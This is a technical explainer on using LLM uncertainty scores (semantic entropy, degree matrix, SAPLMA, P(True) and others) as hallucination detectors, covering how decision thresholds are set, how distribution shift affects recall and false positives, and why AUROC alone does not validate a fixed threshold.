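# Uncertainty scores as hallucination detectors for language models: decision thresholds under distribution shift

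## How an uncertainty score becomes a hallucination detector

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as their true ones. The literature uses the term loosely. In question answering, where tests come with reference answers, a simple working definition of a hallucination is an answer that a judge marks incorrect against the reference, though judges, human or machine, also make mistakes.

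Uncertainty estimation (UE) methods score each answer using only the model's own token probabilities, internal states, repeated outputs or self-assessment. The score should be high when the answer is wrong. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tests 19 of these methods. It defines a UE method as any function that takes a question and a generated answer and returns a real number, and it excludes detectors that consult the Internet or other documents.

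To use an uncertainty score as a hallucination detector, the operator of a question-answering service sets a decision threshold, and the service flags every answer that scores above it. The threshold helps the operator decide whether to show an answer, withhold it or send it to a person for review. Research papers mostly skip this step and compare methods with metrics that don't need a threshold. Two such metrics are AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, and the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much rejecting the most uncertain answers raises the average quality of the rest. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly all of this work was designed for one question and one answer at a time, even as models increasingly run as agents that plan and call tools over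 many steps.

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that some works use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, define uncertainty as a property of the question, measured by how widely the model's possible answers spread, while confidence is a property of one particular answer. A detector can use either, since flipping the sign of a confidence value makes it an uncertainty score.

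### Scoring one answer

Suppose a user asks which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, and the model replies "Chicago" instead of the correct answer, St. Louis. Uncertainty estimation (UE) methods fall into four families, each using different evidence that an answer may be wrong.

**Token probabilities.** At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so each token of the reply has a probability attached. The simplest score is the length-normalised log-probability, with its sign flipped so that higher means less certain:

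$$U(x,s) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *s* the answer and *L* its length in tokens. If the model gave the four tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, the score is about 0.27. We divide by *L* because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer looks improbable whatever its content. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concede that this correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. The score also depends on things other than truth. For example, a rare place name lowers the probability of a sentence even when the sentence is right.

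Semantic entropy tries to remove one such distraction, the choice of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it on the grounds that a model may split its probability between two phrasings of one fact without being uncertain about the fact. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question, and a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment makes that call. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, their classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about given passages. The last step adds up the probability in each cluster *C* and takes the entropy over clusters:

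$$SE(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

For the Olympics question, say five samples come back: "St. Louis", "It was St. Louis, Missouri", "St. Louis hosted them", "Chicago" and "The host was Chicago". That makes two clusters, one of three answers and one of two. Farquhar and colleagues offer a discrete variant for models that expose no token probabilities, in which a cluster's probability is just its share of the samples. So the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and

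$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

The entropy would have been ln 5, about 1.61, if the method had treated the five wordings as five different answers, and 0 if all five samples had agreed in meaning.

Implementations use different formulas, which affects the choice of threshold. The 2023 version and Bakman and colleagues take an unweighted average of the clusters' negative log-probabilities, whereas the 2024 paper uses a weighted average. With the same shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the unweighted form gives about 0.71 instead of 0.67. The gap is small in this example, but a threshold tuned on one formula may not suit the other, even though both go by the same name.

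**Agreement among sampled answers.** The methods of Lin, Trivedi and Sun also sample several answers but never touch the token probabilities, so they work on a model that returns nothing but text. They compute a similarity *w* between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers, again with an entailment model, and treat the answers as points in a network. The degree of answer *j*, written *D<sub>jj</sub>*, is the sum of its similarities to all *m* answers, itself included. An answer with many close neighbours has a high degree. The degree-matrix scores are

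$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_j (m - D_{jj})}{m^2}, \qquad C_{\text{Deg}}(x,s_j) = \frac{D_{jj}}{m}$$

where *U* is the average dissimilarity between answers and *C* the confidence in one of them. If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 across clusters, the three St. Louis answers have degree 3 and the two Chicago answers degree 2. *U* is then 12/25, or 0.48.

Eccentricity takes the same network and turns it into a map. From the similarity matrix *W* the method forms the graph Laplacian $I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, takes the eigenvectors with the *k* smallest eigenvalues, and reads off *k* coordinates for each answer. Writing *v′<sub>j</sub>* for the offset of answer *j* from the centre of the map,

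$$U_{\text{Ecc}}(x) = \lVert [v'_1,\dots,v'_m] \rVert_2, \qquad C_{\text{Ecc}}(x,s_j) = -\lVert v'_j \rVert_2$$

Answers scattered far from the centre mean high uncertainty. With *k* = 2, the Olympics example works out to exactly 1.

Semantic entropy scores the same five answers at 0.67, the degree matrix at 0.48 and eccentricity at 1.00, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the reply under every method except the degree matrix. Semantic entropy assigns its 0.67 to the question, whichever city the user sees, while the degree matrix also gives each answer its own confidence, 0.6 for St. Louis and 0.4 for Chicago. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that answer-specific values were generally better at predicting whether an individual answer was right.

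**Internal states.** A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to each token, and these may carry information about truth that never reaches the output. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier called SAPLMA to read them. It's a small neural network *f* with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which turns the activations *h* from one layer of the language model into a probability that the statement is true. As an uncertainty score:

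$$U_{\text{SAPLMA}} = 1 - \sigma(f(h))$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training data were 6,084 statements with true or false labels, on six topics from cities to chemical elements, and the test topic was always one that the classifier had not seen. Accuracy averaged 71% to 83% depending on the language model. It was uneven, though: with the best layer of OPT-6.7b, an older open model, the classifier got 81% of statements about cities right and only 61% of those about animals. Chance was about 50%.

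The attention score needs no trained classifier. Attention maps are matrices that record how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it and on itself. Because no token can draw on later ones, each matrix *A* is triangular, and the logarithm of its determinant reduces to a sum along the diagonal:

$$\log\det A = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A_{jj}$$

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) computes the attention score from these sums, averaged over the *m* tokens of the question and answer. This requires only one pass through the model and no extra samples. When the original model is closed, the method runs the same text through an open substitute and uses that model's attention instead.

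Papers disagree on whether higher or lower attention scores indicate hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that hallucinations go with higher scores, whereas *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats a weakened attention diagonal, which lowers the score, as a possible sign of hallucination. The two papers study different models and tasks, so they could both be right about their own. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to check the direction on labelled answers first. Labels can also be used to choose the layer. The 2025 paper finds the optimal threshold for each layer on a validation set and keeps the layer that performs best.

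**Self-assessment.** The remaining methods put the question back to the model. P(True) shows it the question, some sampled answers and the reply under test, and asks whether the reply is true. The uncertainty score is

$$U_{P(\text{True})} = 1 - P(\text{"True"} \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_m, s)$$

that is, one minus the probability of the token "True" (or of the option letter that stands for it). Farquhar and colleagues add up to 20 solved examples to the prompt, each with its correct verdict, so their version does use labels, although nobody retrains the model. Bakman and colleagues leave the examples out. Verbalised confidence is cruder. The prompt requests a number *c* from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be true, and the score is 1 − *c*/100.

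In a variant, a second model converts the hedging in the answer, words like "probably" and "might", into a number. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared this score with token probabilities and the confidence numbers that models state. Across 80 models on a multiple-choice exam, the hedging score did best overall.

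In practice, what an operator can see of the model narrows the choice before accuracy comes into it.

| Method | Access needed | Extra sampled answers | Trained on labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | Token probabilities | None | No |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text alone for the discrete variant | 5 in Bakman and colleagues, 10 in Farquhar and colleagues | No |
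| Degree matrix, eccentricity | Text | 20 in Lin, Trivedi and Sun, though 3 already help | No |
| SAPLMA | Activations | None | Yes |
| Attention score | Attention maps, possibly from a substitute model | None | No, but labels may pick the layer |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | As for semantic entropy | No, but solved examples may go in the prompt |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | None, only a further prompt | No |

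Bakman and colleagues tested 19 methods, of which only SAPLMA and LARS learn from labelled answers. LARS is a small network that takes as input the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities. The other 17 are unsupervised, meaning that they produce scores without labels, but all 19 need labels to turn a score into a hallucination flag.

### Choosing the threshold

Ranking questions by uncertainty can be useful even without a fixed threshold. When Lin, Trivedi and Sun kept only the half of the trivia questions with the lowest degree-matrix scores, the accuracy of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, rose from 62% to around 90%. Selecting that half requires scores for the whole batch, but a live service handles questions as they arrive, so it needs a fixed threshold to compare each score with.

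That number comes from a calibration set: questions whose answers from the model somebody has already marked right or wrong. Bakman and colleagues describe the procedure in general terms. Pick a performance measure, pick a target level for it, and choose any threshold that reaches the target on the calibration set. A common measure is recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. The price of recall is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of correct answers that the detector flags by mistake. Written as probabilities, for a threshold *t*:

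$$\text{recall} = P(U > t \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(U > t \mid \text{correct})$$

Recall depends only on the wrong answers, so a detector with a 90% recall target can be calibrated using only the wrong answers in the calibration set. The threshold is the highest value that 90% of their scores exceed.

In an invented example, an operator has 500 labelled answers, of which 150 are wrong, so the base rate (the share of all answers that are hallucinations) is 30%. The score is discrete semantic entropy on five samples. At least one sample disagreed with the rest for 135 of the 150 wrong answers and 105 of the 350 correct ones. The smallest disagreement, four samples against one, scores 0.50, so any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.50 flags exactly the answers with some disagreement. The operator chooses 0.25.

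| | Flagged (score above 0.25) | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 135 hits | 15 misses | 150 |
| Correct answers | 105 false alarms | 245 correct passes | 350 |
| All answers | 240 | 260 | 500 |

Recall is 135/150, or 90%, and the FPR is 105/350, or 30%. Precision, the share of the 240 flagged answers that are wrong, is 56%. Of the 260 answers that pass, 94% are correct, compared with 70% without a detector. The Chicago reply scored 0.67, so the service flags it, and it counts as a hit.

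In each of the 15 misses, all five samples gave the same wrong answer, so the score was 0. The only way to catch these errors, and to reach 95% recall with this score, is to flag every answer the model gives. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, errors that are arbitrary in the sense that another random seed might have produced a different answer. A misconception absorbed from the training data tends to produce the same wrong answer every time.

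The score is also coarse. Five samples can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy has seven possible values, from 0 to 1.61, and recall changes in jumps as the threshold moves. If the 4–1 splits account for 21 of the wrong answers, raising the threshold past 0.50 drops recall from 90% to 76%, and no threshold gives a recall in between. More samples or token probabilities make the steps finer, but more samples take more computing time, and token probabilities require access to them.

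Even without such steps, the 90% recall is an estimate based on the 150 wrong answers among the 500 labeled ones, and its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. For a very accurate model, 500 labels would contain far fewer errors, so the recall estimate would be less precise.

### What can change after the threshold is set

All of this assumes that later answers resemble those in the calibration set. Distribution shift is any difference between the calibration data and the data in use, or any change in the system that produces the scores. The changes below usually occur together, but they harm the detector in different ways.

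Users may start asking new kinds of questions, which can change how the scores of wrong answers, correct answers or both are distributed, and so change recall and the false positive rate. For example, a model can look uncertain when a question has several acceptable answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun mention a Super Bowl win that belongs to the 2017 season although the game took place in February 2018. A model that alternates between the two years looks uncertain but is right both times. Farquhar and colleagues show a similar failure with a question about a launch date. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the clustering split them and semantic entropy marked a correct answer as a confabulation. A stream of date questions could therefore raise the false positive rate without the model getting any worse. Trained detectors can be affected in two ways, because both their scores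 and their thresholds depend on labelled examples from other data. The trained classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' study lost accuracy when its training questions came from a different dataset.

The base rate may change while the scores within each group stay as they were. Recall and FPR then hold, since each looks at wrong or correct answers alone. What moves is precision. With base rate π, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

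$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If the base rate in the example falls from 30% to 10%, with *r* still 0.9 and *f* still 0.3, precision falls from 56% to 25%, so three out of four flags are false alarms. Real base rates vary far more than this. In the experiments of Lin, Trivedi and Sun, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo got about 13% of its answers wrong on TriviaQA and 37% on the harder Natural Questions, while the much weaker OPT-13B got 74% and 91% wrong. An operator who aims for the highest overall accuracy, rather than a fixed recall, also has to move the threshold when the base rate changes. For a detector based on hidden states, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* chose thresholds on a balanced validation set, but few deployed systems will encounter a balanced mix.

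When an operator changes the prompt, even by adding a harmless instruction to reply in full sentences, the change can affect which answers a fixed threshold flags. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.5 and replies with that single token. The length-normalised score is 0.69. If the same token ends an eight-token sentence whose other seven tokens each have probability 0.98, the average drops to about 0.10. A threshold of 0.3 therefore flags the short reply and passes the long one, although the probability of "Chicago" is the same in both.

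Lastly, the model or its serving settings may change. A provider can swap in a new version or quantise the weights (store them at lower precision to save memory). Tao and colleagues found that model size, post-training, reasoning mode and quantisation all affect the quality of uncertainty estimates. Reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20% in the models they examined. This improvement also changes the spread of scores, so a threshold chosen before the switch is then applied to a different distribution. The most extreme case is setting the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, to 0. All samples for a question are then identical, so discrete semantic entropy is always 0 and the detector in the example never flags anything.

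### Threshold calibration is not probability calibration

Two procedures share the word "calibration". Threshold calibration is the one just described, choosing a cut-off that meets a target such as 90% recall. Probability calibration maps scores to probabilities that match observed error rates. Tao and colleagues state the ideal for an uncertainty *u* between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid U = u) = 1 - u$$

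If uncertainty scores are calibrated, 80% of answers with a score of 0.2 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by uncertainty and averages the gap between each bin's accuracy and the accuracy its scores imply.

A score can support a good threshold even if it can't be read as a probability. Lin, Trivedi and Sun call their own raw confidence values "hardly interpretable". Eccentricity, for example, might be 10 or 0.4. This doesn't matter for a recall target, because only the order of the scores counts. Conversely, a method that gives every answer an uncertainty of 0.3 when 30% of answers are wrong is perfectly calibrated, but it can't serve as a detector because any threshold flags either every answer or none.

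With probabilities, an operator can set the threshold from the relative harm of missed hallucinations and false alarms, without choosing a recall target. If a missed hallucination does nine times the harm of a false alarm, the sensible rule is to flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But the mapping from scores to probabilities also comes from labelled answers, and if it preserves the order of the scores, converting the threshold with the same mapping flags exactly the same answers as before. Recalibrating the probabilities on old data therefore does not protect the detector from distribution shift.

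## Why a good AUROC does not fix a threshold

The research literature on UE methods mostly reports AUROC, but a high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector will work. AUROC only measures how well the scores rank answers. A threshold depends on the scores' values, which can change a lot without changing the ranking.

### What the common metrics measure

Suppose a UE method scores seven answers. The three wrong ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four correct ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. To compute AUROC, pair every wrong answer with every correct one and count how often the wrong answer scores higher, with half credit for a tie:

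$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_w n_c}\sum_{i \in \text{wrong}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{correct}}\left(\mathbb{1}[u_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[u_i = u_j]\right)$$

Here *n<sub>w</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of wrong and correct answers. The wrong answer has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold falls. This area equals the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher.

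AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. If we go down the list from the most uncertain answer, precision is 1/1 at the first wrong answer, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, and the average is 0.76. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision equal to the base rate at any recall, so chance level here is 3/7, or 0.43.

PRR follows the answers that remain as the operator rejects the most uncertain ones. Write *A* for their average quality over all rejection levels. Then

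$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

If the operator rejects zero to six of the seven answers, *A* is 0.75 with these scores, 0.57 with random scores and 0.86 with a perfect order. The PRR is therefore 0.62. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when a judge grades answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the only one of the four metrics that reads the scores as probabilities:

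$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{error rate}(B_m) - \text{mean score}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where *B<sub>m</sub>* is a bin of answers with similar scores. With two bins split at 0.5, the lower four scores average 0.25 and one of those four answers is wrong, a gap of zero. The upper three average 0.73 and two of them are wrong, a gap of 0.07. The weighted total is 0.03.

Now square every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81, 0.7 becomes 0.49 and so on, and keep the threshold at 0.5.

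| Metric | What an operator learns from it | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a wrong answer outranks a correct one | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | How many flags are right, averaged over recall levels | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| PRR | How much rejection helps, relative to a perfect order | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ECE | How far the scores miss the observed error rates | 0.03 | 0.15 |
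| Recall at 0.5 | How many wrong answers this threshold flags | 67% | 33% |
| FPR at 0.5 | How many correct answers this threshold flags | 25% | 0% |

### A shift that AUROC cannot detect

This holds for any strictly increasing function *g*, and the proof is short. By definition *g(a)* > *g(b)* exactly when *a* > *b*, and *g(a)* = *g(b)* exactly when *a* = *b*. So for every pair

$$\mathbb{1}[g(u_i) > g(u_j)] = \mathbb{1}[u_i > u_j], \qquad \mathbb{1}[g(u_i) = g(u_j)] = \mathbb{1}[u_i = u_j]$$

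and the AUROC sum stays the same term by term. AUPRC and PRR use only the order too, so they don't change either. An operator who knew *g* could move the threshold from *t* to *g(t)* and flag exactly the same answers as before. The trouble is that in deployment nobody knows *g*.

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and have mean 0 for correct answers and mean 2 for wrong ones. The difference between a random wrong score and a random correct one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), about 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 90% recall, the threshold must be 1.28 below the mean for wrong answers, at 0.72. Suppose every score then falls or rises by 1 while the threshold stays at 0.72.

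| | Recall | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | 90% | 24% | 0.92 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 61% | 4% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 99% | 61% | 0.92 |

In a batch of 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, the detector at first misses 40 errors and raises 142 false alarms. After the scores fall, it misses 156 errors and raises 26 false alarms. Its precision rises from 72% to 90%, so a reviewer who looks only at flagged answers would conclude that the detector had improved.

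Like AUROC, FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% recall, does not show how well a fixed threshold works when scores shift. *D$^2$HScore* (2025), a paper on hallucination detection, defines FPR@95 using whichever threshold brings recall closest to 95% on the same answers being evaluated. For the bell curves, this gives 36% in all three rows of the table because the threshold moves with the scores.

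A real detector can fail in this way. *REALIS* (2026) benchmarks detectors of AI-generated images rather than wrong answers, but the statistics are the same. On its Expert images, a detector called LASTED has an AUROC of 0.81 but a recall of only 12% at the default threshold of 0.5, because it scores almost all images, real and generated, below 0.5. Averaged over all detectors, recall at that threshold was 72% on the validation images and 45% on the Expert ones, while the FPR stayed at 16%. So the scores of generated images seem to have fallen, while those of real images changed little. Unlike the shift in the example, this kind usually lowers AUROC as well, because one group's scores move towards the other's.

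### Equal AUROC, different false alarms

Even without distribution shift, AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms come with a given recall. A detector could score 84% of wrong answers above every correct answer but fail to separate the other 16% from correct ones, perhaps because the model repeats those errors in every sample. Its AUROC would be 0.84 plus half of 0.16, or 0.92, the same as the bell-curve detector's.

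| Recall target | FPR of the bell-curve detector | FPR of the other detector |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 0% |
| 90% | 24% | 38% |
| 95% | 36% | 69% |

Which one is better depends entirely on the target.

A similar difference shows up in medical data. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on five vision-language models, using 4,392 questions about endoscopy images. For one of the models, Lingshu-32B, they computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step of the answer. Averaging the entropy over the tokens gave an AUROC of 74.6 (out of 100) and an AUPRC of 74.8, while taking the maximum gave 74.7 and 62.0. Both scores used the same answers and labels, so the base rate can't explain the gap in AUPRC. The average must have ranked more of the real errors near the top, so a clinic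 with time to check only a few answers would probably do better with it.

### The base rate

A change in the base rate alone moves precision but not recall or FPR, as the previous section showed, and it leaves AUROC alone too. With 90% recall and 24% FPR, precision is about 72% when 40% of answers are wrong. When 5% are wrong,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.24} \approx 0.17$$

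so five flags out of six are false alarms, from a detector whose AUROC is still 0.92.

The share of answers that the detector flags also falls in this case, from 50% to 27%. By coincidence, it would fall to 27% too if the base rate stayed at 40% and all scores dropped by 1. An operator therefore can't tell from the number of flags alone whether the model has become much better or the detector has started to miss four errors in ten, and needs labels to find out.

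AUPRC does depend on the base rate, so it is easy to misread. In the endoscopy benchmark, the detector RadFlag draws ten more answers from the model and measures how well they support the original one. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, got 76.5% of its answers wrong, so flagging its answers at random would give an AUPRC of about 76.5. RadFlag's AUPRC on this model was 73. Its AUROC was 37, which means that given a wrong answer and a right one, it usually gave the wrong one the lower hallucination score.

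| Detector and model | Base rate (%) | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag on MedGemma-4B | 76.5 | 37.0 | 73.1 |
| RadFlag on LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0 | 45.6 | 72.1 |
| Length-normalised log-probability on Lingshu-32B | 44.1 | 72.7 | 71.1 |

The last row has the lowest AUPRC of the three detectors, but it is the only one that beats chance. The base rates depend on how strictly the benchmark grades answers. Lawal and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if an automatic judge scored it below the full 1.0.

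Detectors like RadFlag can rank answers backwards partly because a model may repeat an error consistently. Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples for an image of the cecum, and a detector based on contradictions between samples scored that answer at 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the five models, 8.9% of wrong answers had at least 80% agreement between samples.

Lawal and colleagues note that clinical use requires a fixed operating point, and they expect their best detector, ReXTrust, to have acceptable precision at 80% recall because its AUROC is above 79 on every model. They give no measured precision, and the inference is weak because precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. ReXTrust's lowest AUROC was 79.9, on LLaVA-v1.6-7B. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, 80% recall would mean an FPR of about 37%. Precision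 would be 86% at that model's base rate of 74%, but 10% for a model that gets 5% of its answers wrong.

### Good ranking and good calibration are separate

AUROC doesn't show where the scores lie, and a good AUROC appears to be only weak evidence of good calibration. Tao and colleagues computed AUROC and ECE for their 80 models, using token probabilities, stated confidence and hedging, and compared how the two metrics ranked the models. The rank correlation was generally low, and close to zero for hedging.

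A model's accuracy did not indicate how good its uncertainty scores were either. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models, but its token probabilities had a high ECE and a low AUROC. Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode was about 15 points less accurate, but all three of its uncertainty scores performed well. AUROC also depended on the subject: it was over 10% higher in maths, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. So an AUROC from an exam with a lot of maths may overstate how well a detector works on legal questions.

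Some of the high AUROCs had little to do with uncertainty. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The model that scored hedging tended to rate these replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. Fixing the formatting problem would presumably remove this signal.

A smaller experiment shows how much a score's ranking quality and calibration can differ. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) observed that entropy scores from repeated sampling rank answers well but can't be read as probabilities. They converted the scores to probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve *p* = σ(*As* + *B*) to labelled answers, where *s* is the raw score and σ is the same function as in the SAPLMA formula. When *A* is positive, the curve is increasing, so the AUROC stays the same by the proof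 above. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to state these calibrated values itself. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated uncertainty and the outcome (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one).

| Training reward | Trivia-style questions: AUROC | Trivia-style questions: ECE | School maths: AUROC | School maths: ECE |
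|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 83.4 | 15.7% | 66.9 | 33.3% |
| Calibrated entropy | 81.5 | 7.2% | 66.7 | 3.2% |

The training questions were trivia-style, so the maths problems were unfamiliar. The two versions tie on AUROC there, but only one gives error risks that an operator could rely on to flag every answer with a stated risk above 10%. This result comes from one model and one unfamiliar dataset, so it doesn't establish that entropy training is generally better. The low ECE also doesn't make a good detector. If the scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.67, a threshold that catches 90% of wrong answers would also flag about three quarters of correct ones.

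### Sampling error and coarse scores

Recall at a threshold is a proportion, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

where *r* is the recall and *n* counts only the wrong answers. Suppose an operator labels 500 answers. At a base rate of 40%, 200 of them are wrong and a recall of 90% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. At a base rate of 5% only 25 are wrong and the error is 6 points, so the true recall could plausibly be below 80%. The FPR is much easier to pin down in that case, to about 2 points, because it rests on the 475 correct answers.

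A later check of recall adds its own sampling error. If the operator sets the threshold on 25 wrong answers and measures recall on 25 new ones, the difference between target and measured recall has a standard error of about 8.5 points even if nothing has shifted. A drop from 90% to 80% would therefore be hard to distinguish from sampling error, although the drop to 61% in the bell-curve example would still be clear.

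AUROC has sampling error too. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, estimated this error by resampling the test answers 1,000 times. For perplexity, a score based on token probabilities, the AUROC on 1,964 trivia answers was 83.1, with a 95% interval from 81.3 to 84.9. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that left 33 answers to test, it was 52.6, with an interval from 29.6 to 77.4, so perplexity could be a decent detector there or could rank answers backwards. The true uncertainty is greater, because the resampling didn't repeat the text generation, the labelling or the training of detectors.

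More labels reduce sampling error, but they don't help when scores take only a few values. In the previous section's invented example, recall jumped from 76% to 90% because 14% of the wrong answers shared one score. The operator could get 80% recall by flagging answers at the tied score with a probability of 4/14, but then the service might flag one answer and pass an identical one.

Scores can be coarse because of how software handles missing or unreadable output. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the model grades its own answer, and if the token probabilities for that grade are missing, the software assigns 0 or 1 based on the text. When a reply should state the model's confidence but the software can't find a number in it, the software assigns 0.5. Moving the threshold from just above 0.5 to just below it then flags all of these unreadable replies instead of none.

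With only two values there is a single useful threshold, and its AUROC is simply

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

A yes-or-no score with 90% recall and 30% FPR has an AUROC of 0.80, but an operator who wants 95% recall can reach it only by flagging everything. The 0.80 depends on giving half credit for ties. The formula in *D$^2$HScore* counts only strict wins, which would make the AUROC 0.63.

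### The case for AUROC, and what to report beside it

A researcher who compares uncertainty estimation methods doesn't know who will use them. A hospital where a clinician reviews each flag will accept many false alarms to catch one more error, while the makers of a quiz app may accept more missed errors to avoid false alarms. Any threshold in a paper would build in one of these preferences. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and it also allows comparison across datasets with very different base rates, which AUPRC and precision do not.

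AUROC also makes it possible to compare scores that have no common scale. In Li and colleagues' software, perplexity can run up to 10 billion, self-evaluation stays between 0 and 1, and a score based on hidden states can be negative, so no single threshold makes sense for all three. Comparing AUROCs can still show whether extra computation improves the ranking of answers. On four datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, perplexity had an average AUROC of 77.3 and took 4.5 seconds per 100 answers. A method that checks five extra samples for contradictions had 77.0 and took 441 seconds. It's therefore reasonable that Li and colleagues use AUROC as their primary metric, though they warn that the benchmark doesn't certify a detector for high-stakes use.

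AUROC is an average that includes thresholds hardly anyone would choose. Half the width of the ROC curve covers false positive rates above 50%, where the service flags most of its correct answers.

AUROC can also hide the direction of a score. Li and colleagues used the full test set to decide whether high or low values indicate hallucination before computing their confidence intervals. They applied the same rule in their main results, which contain no AUROC below 50. If the rule picks the better direction, RadFlag's 37 would have appeared as 63. Picking the better direction is harmless when testing whether a score contains information, but an operator has to choose a direction before the test answers arrive. It also inflates the AUROC of weak detectors on small datasets. If about a third of 33 answers belong to one class, a score with no information would average an AUROC of about 59 after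 such a choice.

*HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark, comes closer to what an operator needs. Its primary metric is AUROC, but it also reports precision, recall, ECE and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), with the F1 threshold chosen on a separate validation split. F1 can be misleading because it does not count correct answers that the detector leaves unflagged. At the 76.5% base rate of MedGemma-4B, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.87. In *REALIS*, the detector with the second-best F1 on the Expert images flagged 59% of the real ones.

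The most useful results to add to AUROC are recall and FPR at a fixed threshold. Researchers choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers, then test it unchanged on both similar data and data from elsewhere. Papers should report precision with the base rate, and recall with the number of wrong answers and a confidence interval. For scores that take only a few values, they should also list the recall levels the detector can reach. For every score, researchers should decide whether high or low values indicate a hallucination before they look at the test labels. Those who test many methods can summarise the gap between target and achieved recall in one number, the average recall error (ARE).

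## What conformal methods guarantee, and what happens when the data shift

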